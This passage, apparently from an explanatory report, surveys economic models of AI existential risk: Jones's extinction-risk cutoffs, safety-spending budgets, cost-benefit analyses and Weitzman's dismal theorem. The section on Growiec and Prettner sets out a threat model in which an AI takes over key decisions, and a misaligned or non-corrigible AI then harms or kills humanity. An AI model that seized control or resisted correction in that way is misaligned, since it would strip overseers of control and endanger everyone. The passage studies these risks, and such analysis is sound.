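Medical progress changes the result far more than wealth does. If AI cuts the mortality rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the cutoff for 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent at γ = 2, and from 1.9 percent to 26.5 percent at γ = 3.

The reason is that extra years of life do not run into the ceiling. A person with a comfortable income gains little from doubling it but a great deal from living another century. A Markus' Academy summary of a 2023 lecture by Jones describes the trade as "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption". In the model, halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. A lasting benefit is then worth 1/0.015 instead of 1/0.02, a third more, so a planner would accept about a 25 percent risk of extinction in exchange for halving mortality.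 Faster growth adds only a few percentage points to that. At γ = 2, halved mortality would justify a risk of 26 percent even if growth stayed at 2 percent.

Even if AI reduced mortality by only a tenth, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be almost 10 percent, twice the figure for growth alone. Amodei forecasts cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, which would probably reduce mortality by more than that.

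The comparison favors AI, however, because it assumes that mortality without AI stays at 1 percent for ever, with no further medical progress. If ordinary research reduced mortality to 0.75 percent and AI reduced it to 0.5 percent, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be about 18 percent. The planner also cannot wait to adopt AI until it is safer. Waiting would still hurt people who are old or ill now, but most of the people who live 200 years in the model could do so even after a delay.

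### Caring more about the future

In Jones's model, caring more about future generations makes someone less willing to risk extinction only if AI does not reduce mortality. Ordinary growth would bring later generations close to the ceiling on utility anyway, so without mortality gains they would gain very little from a singularity, but they would lose everything in an extinction. The cutoff, which is the highest extinction risk worth accepting, therefore approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. When Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the cutoff for a singularity falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at γ = 3.

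If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff to 91 percent. Mortality is part of the effective discount rate, which is now 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. A permanent benefit is worth eleven times as much at the lower rate, so a planner who cares only about expected welfare will accept up to a ten-in-eleven risk of extinction to get it.

This result depends heavily on population growth. The birth rate in the model stays the same when people live longer, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person. Jones responds with a simpler model in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population only once, and a planner who does not discount the future accepts a risk of up to 50 percent, which is still very high but well below 91 percent.

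A later version of the model, which Houlden describes, uses one discount rate for a person's own life and another for future generations. If people discount their own later years at 1 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years makes each life a third more valuable in every generation. The cutoff is then about 25 percent. In his 2025 talk, Jones reported that this figure holds even when the discount rate for future generations is zero. The 25 percent figure summarizes the mortality exception better than 91 percent does, because it doesn't depend on the population growing faster forever.

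The acceptable risk also depends on how extra people are valued. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* supposes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. A planner who adds up everybody's utility then accepts a 52 percent risk of extinction. A planner for whom welfare rises only with the logarithm of population accepts 36 percent, and one with stronger diminishing returns to population accepts 8 percent. Economists have no agreed way of choosing between these approaches.

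### An AI that takes over

Growiec and Prettner, in the April 2026 version of their paper, reach much more cautious conclusions. They also describe the danger in more detail, as a sequence of events. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, the AI may still fail to be corrigible, meaning that its goals do not adjust correctly as circumstances change, and this has probability p₄. The probability of doom is the sum of the two paths to it:

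p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With all four probabilities at one half, the sum is 12.5 percent plus 6.25 percent, or about 19 percent.

Growiec and Prettner argue that the gains, like the danger, depend on the takeover, because slow human judgment prevents explosive growth as long as people make the decisions. This is a strong assumption. If an economy could grow at 10 percent a year with people still in charge, a society could have most of the gains without the takeover, and at γ of 2 or more, growth beyond 10 percent would be worth very little.

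They list several ways a takeover could end badly. The AI may have no regard for humans and use up what they need to live. Its goal may leave out something essential, such as fresh water, or include something deadly, such as a new and addictive drug. Side effects of rapid growth may build up until they kill people. Or the AI may stop working after humans have lost the ability to run the economy without it. Several of these could happen long after the takeover, whereas in Jones's second model the danger ends on the first day.

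Their planner compares a future without a takeover, in which consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year, with a future after a takeover, in which it grows at 5 to 40 percent. They vary the discount rate from 0.2 to 5 percent and the risk aversion coefficient, γ, from 0.7 to 2. Their baseline case uses a discount rate of 3 percent, a γ of 1.5 and growth after takeover of 30 percent, which they call optimistic. The results below vary only γ from this baseline.

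| γ | Latest-acceptable doom: if extinction is certain, it must come at least this long after takeover | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Highest acceptable long-run yearly risk, if the risk rises with consumption up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years | Anything short of certainty | 8.9% |
| 1 | 42 years | 45% | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% | 0.00004% |

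If the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit, a planner with γ of 1.5 or 2 refuses AI altogether unless consumption has practically no effect on risk. At γ = 2, the planner refuses AI that carries a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction, even if it would be perfectly safe afterwards. At γ = 1.5, the planner tolerates that same risk plus a 1.2 percent chance that a non-corrigible AI will kill everyone 50 years later.

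If utility has no ceiling, the planner can accept extreme risks. At γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the future with a safe AI has infinite value, so any chance of reaching it is worth taking, however small. With a discount rate of only 0.2 percent, the future without AI also has infinite value, because even ordinary growth produces unlimited total wellbeing over time. The planner then refuses any AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually, however late.

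Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient society accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction, which holds in their results for log utility. As the discount rate falls from 5 to 0.2 percent, the highest acceptable risk rises from 34 to 88 percent. At γ = 1.5 it mostly falls, from 0.28 to 0.08 percent, because utility then has a ceiling, as in Jones's model.

### Why the two sets of cutoffs differ so much

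At γ = 1.5, Jones's formula allows a 10 percent risk of extinction in exchange for 10 percent growth, while Growiec and Prettner's model allows a 0.28 percent risk for 30 percent growth. Almost all of the difference comes from the value of a year of life in each model.

Jones chooses the ceiling on utility so that a year of life is worth six times consumption at every value of γ. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and give a life at that minimum a utility of zero, the same as death. The value of a year of life then depends on how far above the minimum people are today. Their cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum. That number looks like a year's consumption in dollars, which would make the minimum in the model about one dollar a year.

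If consumption is 47,000 times subsistence, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption with log utility, 430 at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 at γ = 2. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, 430 years of consumption is $17 million, but people behave as if their whole remaining life were worth around $10 million.

Using Jones's value of 6 instead of theirs, while keeping their growth and discount rates, raises the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent at γ = 1.5, and from 0.001 percent to about 8 percent at γ = 2. Their extreme caution therefore comes at least as much from an implausible value of life as from the danger of AI. Their point that the risk can persist after a takeover still holds, and it is important because a small yearly risk that never ends adds up to near-certain extinction.

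They also leave out most of the mortality exception. They treat the possibility that AI might help prevent pandemics or nuclear war as equivalent to Jones's halving of mortality, then dismiss it because the natural risk of extinction is tiny beside the risk from AI. But Jones's exception is about the ordinary death rate of individuals, 1 percent a year, which is far larger than any natural risk of extinction.

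### Is extinction just many deaths at once?

The mortality exception depends on counting the end of humanity as the sum of individual deaths. Jones points out that his planner treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. For 8 billion people, each means 800 million expected deaths. Counting future generations doesn't change this, because the population in the model grows at a fixed rate. If a tenth of people die, every later generation is a tenth smaller, which is the same expected loss as a one-in-ten chance that there are no later generations.

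If a plague killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could have more children and the population might recover within a few generations, whereas extinction would be permanent. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two risks should not count equally, and that accounting for this could lower his cutoffs.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare how selfish people and people who care about their descendants should weigh the risk of extinction. They give each person a yearly chance m of dying individually and a yearly chance M of dying because humanity goes extinct. A completely selfish person discounts the future at roughly m + M and has no reason to care which of the two kills them. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts at roughly m + M − b, where b is the birth rate, because children replace people who die individually, but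 extinction leaves no descendants. If births exactly match individual deaths, only M remains.

For such a family, mortality and extinction are not in the same units. If m halves and births adjust to keep the family the same size, its discount rate does not change, and the main reason for accepting a 25 percent risk disappears. But most people care about more than whether their family line continues. They would also like to see their own grandchildren grow up, and would want the same for their children. The cutoff for a life-extending AI should therefore lie between the 25 to 30 percent that suits selfish individuals and the few percent that growth alone would justify. Where it lies depends on how much of the value of a human life comes from its length, which is an ethical disagreement that a better estimate of γ will not settle.

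Growiec and Prettner add that people who come to believe extinction is likely have less reason to plan for the distant future, so they may become less willing to invest in preventing extinction.

### Whose gamble is it?

Assuming a single planner with a single value of life leaves out large differences between people. At γ = 2, someone with half the average US consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their consumption. The average American would refuse AI that brought 10 percent annual growth and a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction. The person with half the average consumption would use it for more than five years, until their consumption reached 86 percent of today's US average, and would accept a total extinction risk of 10 percent.

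The formula has disturbing implications for people with low incomes. It assigns death a utility of zero, so a life must have positive utility to be better than death. Utility falls to zero at one seventh of US consumption, or about $5,700 a year, when γ = 2, and at around $11,000 when γ = 3. Billions of people live on less than that, and very few of them would agree that they would be no worse off dead. The formula describes the preferences of people near the US average reasonably well, but it should not be used to infer how much danger poor people would choose. Their willingness to gamble is partly real, because an extra dollar matters more to them, and partly a by-product of the mathematics.

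The acceptable risk also depends on who receives the gains. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers households that cannot buy shares in the companies that profit from AI, because founders and private investors hold them. If AI doubled total output but cut such a household's share to a third of what it was, the household's consumption would fall by a third. With enough risk aversion, it would prefer to veto AI, even if enforcing the ban permanently reduced its consumption by some fraction. In the same model, a household that could buy the shares would gain from any singularity that did not kill everyone. A planner who counts only total consumption would treat the two cases as the same, so a cutoff of 5 or 10 percent for extinction risk assumes that the gains are shared.

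Growiec and Prettner suggest that the people who actually decide, political leaders and the heads of AI companies, are unusually tolerant of existential risk, so a value of γ at or below 1 may better describe how the decision will be made than how it should be made.

Society will probably face this decision more than once. AI developers release new models every few months, and each could bring a small risk. If a society accepted a 4.9 percent chance of extinction ten times, its chance of surviving all ten would be about 60 percent. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* raises this problem and notes that accepted risks have to shrink quickly over time for humanity to have a lasting chance of survival.

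In the model, the extinction risk worth accepting for higher consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 2, people already ten times richer than today's Americans would accept only a 0.7 percent risk for a singularity, because they have so little left to gain. The acceptable risk falls more slowly for medical gains. It is about 25 percent for the first halving of mortality, about 17 percent for the second, and 10 percent for the third. A planner who kept accepting these risks until nobody died of natural causes would have taken a 50 percent chance of extinction in total.

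Jones told SIEPR that his results are not predictions or prescriptions. His paper leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Spending on safety could lower the risk, and a planner might do best to wait while that happens. In his view, cutoffs like these apply only once nobody can reduce the risk any further.

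## How much is it worth paying to lower the risk?

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He first thought the question was too open-ended for standard economics, but he found a starting point in Covid-19.

### The Covid-19 comparison

Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans, and Jones puts the mortality risk at around 0.3 percent. To avoid the virus, people cut back on work, travel and shopping, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP. Many experts think the risk of a catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests giving up a similar share of GDP to lower it could be worthwhile.

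Based on the value of a statistical life, Jones would pay a larger sum, $100,000 per person, to remove a 1 percent risk. This is a one-time payment, and the economy produces about $85,000 per person a year. Spread over two decades, the payment is $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5 percent of GDP.

These two benchmarks differ by a factor of about nine. At the official value of $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk is worth $30,000 a person, while 4 percent of GDP is about $3,400 a person. If Americans paid to avoid AI risk at the rate they paid during Covid-19, removing a 1 percent risk would still be worth about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for a decade.

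Nobody has shown that the Covid-19 response was the right size, and Jones doesn't claim it was. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that society would have given up 28 percent of GDP to escape a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 percent. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that whatever the right amount was, large spending to avoid deadly outcomes is easy to justify. But the 4 percent loss came partly from fear and disruption, so it isn't really a price anybody chose.

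The analogy has other weaknesses. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that during the pandemic people could see who was dying and what the precautions cost, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the investment would be. People who stayed at home also protected mainly themselves, while a country that pays for AI safety protects everyone, including countries that pay nothing. The comparison shows that a rich society can absorb a loss of 4 percent of GDP when it is frightened enough, but not that the same loss would be sensible for AI.

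### A rule for the budget

Jones's model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and safety spending. Extinction may happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and safety spending makes it less likely. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much wellbeing as it is expected to save. Rearranged, that condition becomes:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

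Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year, that value is about 180 years of consumption.

As a rough case, Jones takes low values for each term. He assumes a 1 percent risk and supposes that spending 1 percent more would cut it by 0.01 percent of its current level, so doubling the budget would lower it only to about 0.993 percent. The rule then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. So it could be worth spending 1.8 percent of GDP even if the money reduced the risk very little, because a life is worth so much more than a year's consumption.

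### The calibrated model

The rough case treats effectiveness as fixed, although it should change as the budget grows. The full model therefore specifies how the risk responds to spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. The parameter α determines how quickly the removable risk shrinks as spending, x, rises. Jones sets α by asking what share of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem.

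In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent and half of it can be removed. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. The danger arrives in ten years, γ is 2, the discount rate is 1 percent a year, and future generations are given no weight. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent.

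| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP cuts the removable risk by 20% | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP cuts the removable risk by 80% | 12.5 | 0.57% |
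| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective spending can either raise or lower the best budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk, a smaller budget achieves most of that reduction, so the best budget falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent.

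Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The initial risk varied from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of the runs fell in between, so the best policy in the model is nearly always either a very large programme or none. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 13 percent.

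These figures come from the March 2025 draft, and Jones's August 2025 slides repeat them. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the main result that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. It changes the time frame of the expert warnings from a decade to "a decade or two".

### When the best budget is zero

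The model recommends spending nothing when even the first dollar costs more than it saves. Jones gives an approximate test, in which spending is worthwhile only if this product is above 1:

share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate × years until the danger × willingness to pay

Willingness to pay is the value, in years of GDP, of removing all the removable risk. Someone aged 40 with 40 years left will have 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of life from 180 years of consumption to about 120, after discounting. Removing half of a 1 percent risk is therefore worth 0.005 × 120 = 0.6, or 60 percent of a year's GDP. The baseline product is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

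If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if money could remove only a tenth of the risk, or if spending were a fifth as effective. The model therefore does not support the idea that any probability of extinction, however small, justifies large spending.

That conclusion depends on excluding future generations. Counting one future generation the size of today's population makes survival nearly four times as valuable in the model, and counting a hundred makes it more than 250 times as valuable. If the model counted enough descendants, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk would be worth a large sacrifice.

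### Ten years of sacrifice

Jones's baseline result, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, fails a simple check. The spending would cost 1.58 years of GDP, or about $135,000 a person. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000 a person. By Jones's own estimate, removing all the removable risk would be worth only 60 percent of one year's GDP, yet the recommended spending is more than two and a half times that and would remove two-thirds of the removable risk.

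The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. One period in the model lasts ten years, so one unit of income is ten years' income. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 of those units, but the calculation uses 180 (before the adjustment for age). It therefore counts ten years of sacrifice as one when weighing it against the benefits. Jones's sum of $100,000 a person avoids the problem because he spreads it over the years before comparing it with annual GDP.

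If each year's sacrifice counts in full, the test for spending nothing no longer depends on the number of years. The baseline product becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best budget is zero. The right-hand column below shows the solutions to Jones's equation with that one change.

| Initial risk | Jones's model, % of GDP a year | With all ten years of sacrifice counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
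| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 33 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 40 | 15.8 |

Spending now becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent, up from about a quarter of a percent. At a 1 percent risk, none of the selfish variations that Jones tried would justify any spending, although the one with the most effective spending comes very close. If one future generation counts, the best budget at that risk is about 5 percent of GDP, down from 29.5 percent. A rough recalculation suggests that spending would be justified in about 15 percent of the simulation runs, compared with 67 percent in Jones's version. With initial risks of up to 10 percent, it would be justified in about half.

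If the risk is 5 percent, the median in the researcher survey that Jones cites, his model still supports a very large budget. But his claim that a 1 percent risk is enough, even for entirely selfish people, does not hold at his baseline values.

The rough rule needs the same correction, which cuts its recommended spending from 1.8 percent of consumption a year to 0.18 percent a year for ten years, or about $34 billion a year in the United States. The rule still supports spending because its fixed elasticity makes the first dollars very effective, with returns falling as the budget grows. In the full model, the first billion dollars buys hardly more safety than the hundredth billion.

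### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a conclusion like Jones's without a growth model. They argue that the people alive today are reason enough for governments to prevent catastrophes. They dispute an argument associated with longtermism, that governments should do so mainly because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives.

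Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10 percent risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent risk of a full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a risk of global catastrophe of about 1.85 percent per decade. This gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

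Next they list what the US government could do, including vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They project a cost of less than $400 billion over a decade and assume that the whole package lowers the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, because a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
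2. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If all the benefits arrive in ten years and the discount rate is 7 percent, that is worth $646 billion today.

The benefits are more than one and a half times the costs, under assumptions that are mostly unfavorable to the package. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion. If the package reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, and if each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

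Most of this money would go to biological defence. They estimate that AI safety and governance would take up to $10 billion over the decade, or about $1 billion a year, which is about 0.003 percent of GDP. On their conservative assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of global catastrophe by 0.0016 percentage points, about 1/700 of the AI risk per decade that Ord's figure implies. This test is far easier to pass than Jones's, but it supports a far smaller budget.

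The 0.1-point reduction is the weak step. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many versions of the coming decade and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Their case would fail if the figure were below about one in 1,600. Even if the figure were lower, preventing smaller pandemics would justify the pandemic spending, since Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. AI has no comparable record of past disasters to support the spending on it.

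### What governments may ask of citizens

Shulman and Thornley also set an upper limit on what governments should pay. If the loss of all future generations matters overwhelmingly, governments should accept almost any sacrifice by the present generation for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. They might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To afford this they would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care, and very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures.

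Most citizens have only limited concern for future generations, so Shulman and Thornley call a policy that requires large sacrifices for them democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and keep it. They also think there are moral objections to imposing one. Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, so policies based on it rarely require them to give up much more than they gain.

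They expect little loss of safety from this restraint. Many of the best ways to prevent extinction also save lives soon, so a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would fund them anyway. That would leave less risk for further measures to remove. If safer laboratories halve the chance of an outbreak, for example, an early-warning system that halves the damage from outbreaks prevents only half as much harm as it would have alone.

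Some measures, such as refuges where a few survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild, do almost nothing for people alive today. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think would be enough for extensive refuges. In their view, anyone who wants more should persuade fellow citizens to care more, not lobby for spending that those citizens would reject.

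This limit answers the worry that tiny probabilities could justify anything. Someone who isn't a longtermist might also find it too strict, because they think a generation owes it to its ancestors not to let everything they built end. Like a longtermist, they would still have to persuade the people who pay.

### Is $10 million the right price?

The official value of life comes mostly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Surveys and studies of what people buy typically concern risks of about 1 in 10,000, and Jones applies the value to a risk of 1 percent, which is a hundred times larger. People cannot keep paying at the same rate as the risk grows, because each further payment reduces their well-being more. The model allows for this by making consumption more valuable as people give it up. The error from scaling up should also be modest at a risk of 1 percent, although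 a price of $10 million would make no sense for someone facing certain death.

A harder question is whether society would pay as much to prevent everyone's death as individuals pay to prevent their own. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier looks for evidence in spending on asteroid defence, which also protects against extinction. She reports that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, including a mission that changed an asteroid's path. She guesses that these efforts halved a risk to the country of about 2.4 in a million per year, and she rounds the cost up to $3 billion. Over ten years, that implies a value of about $750,000 for each American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

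If that is the right price, Jones's test product falls from 3 to 0.3 even before any correction for units, and the best budget for a 1 percent risk is zero. Chevalier does not draw this conclusion, and she calls the core message, that society should invest significantly more against AI risk, seemingly incontrovertible. Spending on asteroids may be low because people misjudge rare events, and the public seems to want more of it, since only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey thought NASA should not do this work. Past government spending is evidence of what governments will agree to spend on AI, but much weaker evidence of what they should spend.

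Shulman and Thornley also test a lower price, based on a threshold used to judge medical treatments. American researchers often use $50,000 for each year of healthy life, which inflation and economic growth since the 1990s would raise to more than $100,000. At $100,000, the package is worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs.

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), raised a different objection. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, some 2,000 times less than the official value of life of $10 million, so a programme can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. For $1 billion of AI safety work to save as many lives on average as those charities would with the same money, counting people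 everywhere, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 1 in 40,000. That may be achievable, but it is a much higher bar than the official value of life sets, and people who propose the spending should at least say whether they expect to meet it.

### What the money would buy

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, so the models rely on guesses, which differ widely. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction in catastrophic risk at least 22 times as large for the same sum, though they spread it over three dangers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single AI company that divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety. In that model, shifting computing power from customers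 to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25 percent to 14 percent. Gan presents this as a scenario that rests on judgments about risk.

Jones says in his slides that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1 percent of GDP, is straightforward to justify. At $10 million a life, that is worth spending if it lowers every American's risk of death by at least 0.003 percentage points. In his model's baseline, it would lower the risk by only a little over a third of that. Someone who thinks the baseline is far too pessimistic about what the first $100 billion would achieve can reasonably agree with the slides and reject the baseline.

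Jones lists slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medical research among the possible ways to reduce the risk. The economist Joshua Gans writes in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, which he thinks will not happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, reducing the risk means going without some AI, and that loss could be far larger than any research budget. Lashkari also doubts that safety spending and the pace of development are separate choices, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast companies can build.

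### What people spend now

Estimates of current spending leave out a lot. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next, cites the software engineer Stephen McAleese's estimate, based on grant databases, that worldwide spending was a little over $100 million in the year before Jones's paper. Philanthropic funding has grown quickly since. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide to grant-makers, lists about $550 million for 2025, with about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. The foundation Coefficient Giving provided $400 million of the 2025 total. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and it counts some grants twice.

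Neither source covers what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which may be larger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, at least $5.9 billion of it on training, research and internal use. The published categories don't show how much went to safety, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. Gan mentions a proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. At the first-half rate, a third of Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use would come to about $4 billion a year.

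Growiec and Prettner describe spending on safety as close to zero percent of world output, which would be true even if total spending were ten times what philanthropists give. Jones's minimum of 1 percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times the philanthropic money expected for 2026. Lashkari's figure for all US investment in AI is about the same share of GDP. Safety research probably could not use that much money well within a few years. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a second commenter on the forum post feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, because people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the danger.

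A smaller increase avoids most of this difficulty. Suppose donors spent another $1.8 billion a year for ten years, and that doubling the budget cut a 1 percent risk only to 0.993 percent, as in Jones's rough case. The programme would cost $18 billion, and the benefit to Americans alone would be about $235 billion at $10 million a life. At Chevalier's price of $750,000 a life, the benefit would be about $18 billion, so the programme would break even.

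## What if nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is?

Every budget in the previous section depended on the probability it started from. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino faces risk, but a government deciding what to do about superintelligence is much closer to Knightian uncertainty, because there are no past cases from which to estimate how often superintelligence leads to disaster.

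Frontier AI may pose a harder problem than the one Knight described. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a new drug. A regulator may not know how often the drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. With frontier AI, analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong, so they lack a defined set of outcomes to assign probabilities to.

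Some economists deal with this ignorance by building it into the probabilities. Others give up on probabilities and look for a different rule.

### How ignorance fattens the tail

The best-known attempt to account for ignorance in the probabilities is by the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman. He was writing about climate change, though he included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem. If people have only limited data on how widely outcomes vary, and there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, the expected benefit of guarding against extremes is infinite.

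A simplified case shows how this happens. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred on zero so that people's central forecast is no change. If the outcome is one standard deviation below the forecast, consumption is 39 percent lower than today's. If it is two below, consumption is 63 percent lower.

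For someone with a risk aversion coefficient (γ) of 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/C², where C is their consumption, so it is worth most in the poorest futures. Leaving impatience aside, the average of 1/C² over all possible futures is the amount people should be willing to give up now for one guaranteed unit later. If they know the standard deviation, the average is 1.65, which is finite because the bell curve thins out faster than 1/C² grows as consumption falls.

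Now suppose nobody knows the standard deviation and researchers have to estimate it from ten observations. Those ten might come from an unusually calm period, so a careful forecaster has to allow for the true spread being larger, possibly much larger. Averaging the bell curves for every possible spread gives Student's t-distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail.

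| Distance below the forecast | Consumption, share of today's | Chance of doing at least this badly, spread known | Same chance, spread estimated from 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 37% | 1 in 44 | 1 in 27 |
| 5 standard deviations | 8% | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3,700 |
| 10 standard deviations | 0.7% | about 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 1.3 million |

Far out in this tail, doubling the distance from the forecast divides the probability density by about 2,000. But 1/C² grows exponentially, by a factor of 2.7 with every standard deviation, so it eventually grows faster than the probability falls. In this example, the product of the two shrinks until ten standard deviations below the forecast and then grows without limit, so the average has no finite value. With a hundred observations, the product doesn't start growing until a hundred standard deviations, but the average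 is still infinite, as it is with any finite amount of data.

Taken literally, the result means that people should give up nearly everything they have to reduce this kind of uncertainty. Weitzman does not recommend that. His more modest lesson is that, other things being equal, the vaguer the probability of an extreme disaster, the more that disaster should count. Analysts often do the opposite, treating a tiny, speculative probability as zero because no data supports it.

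### How special are the conditions?

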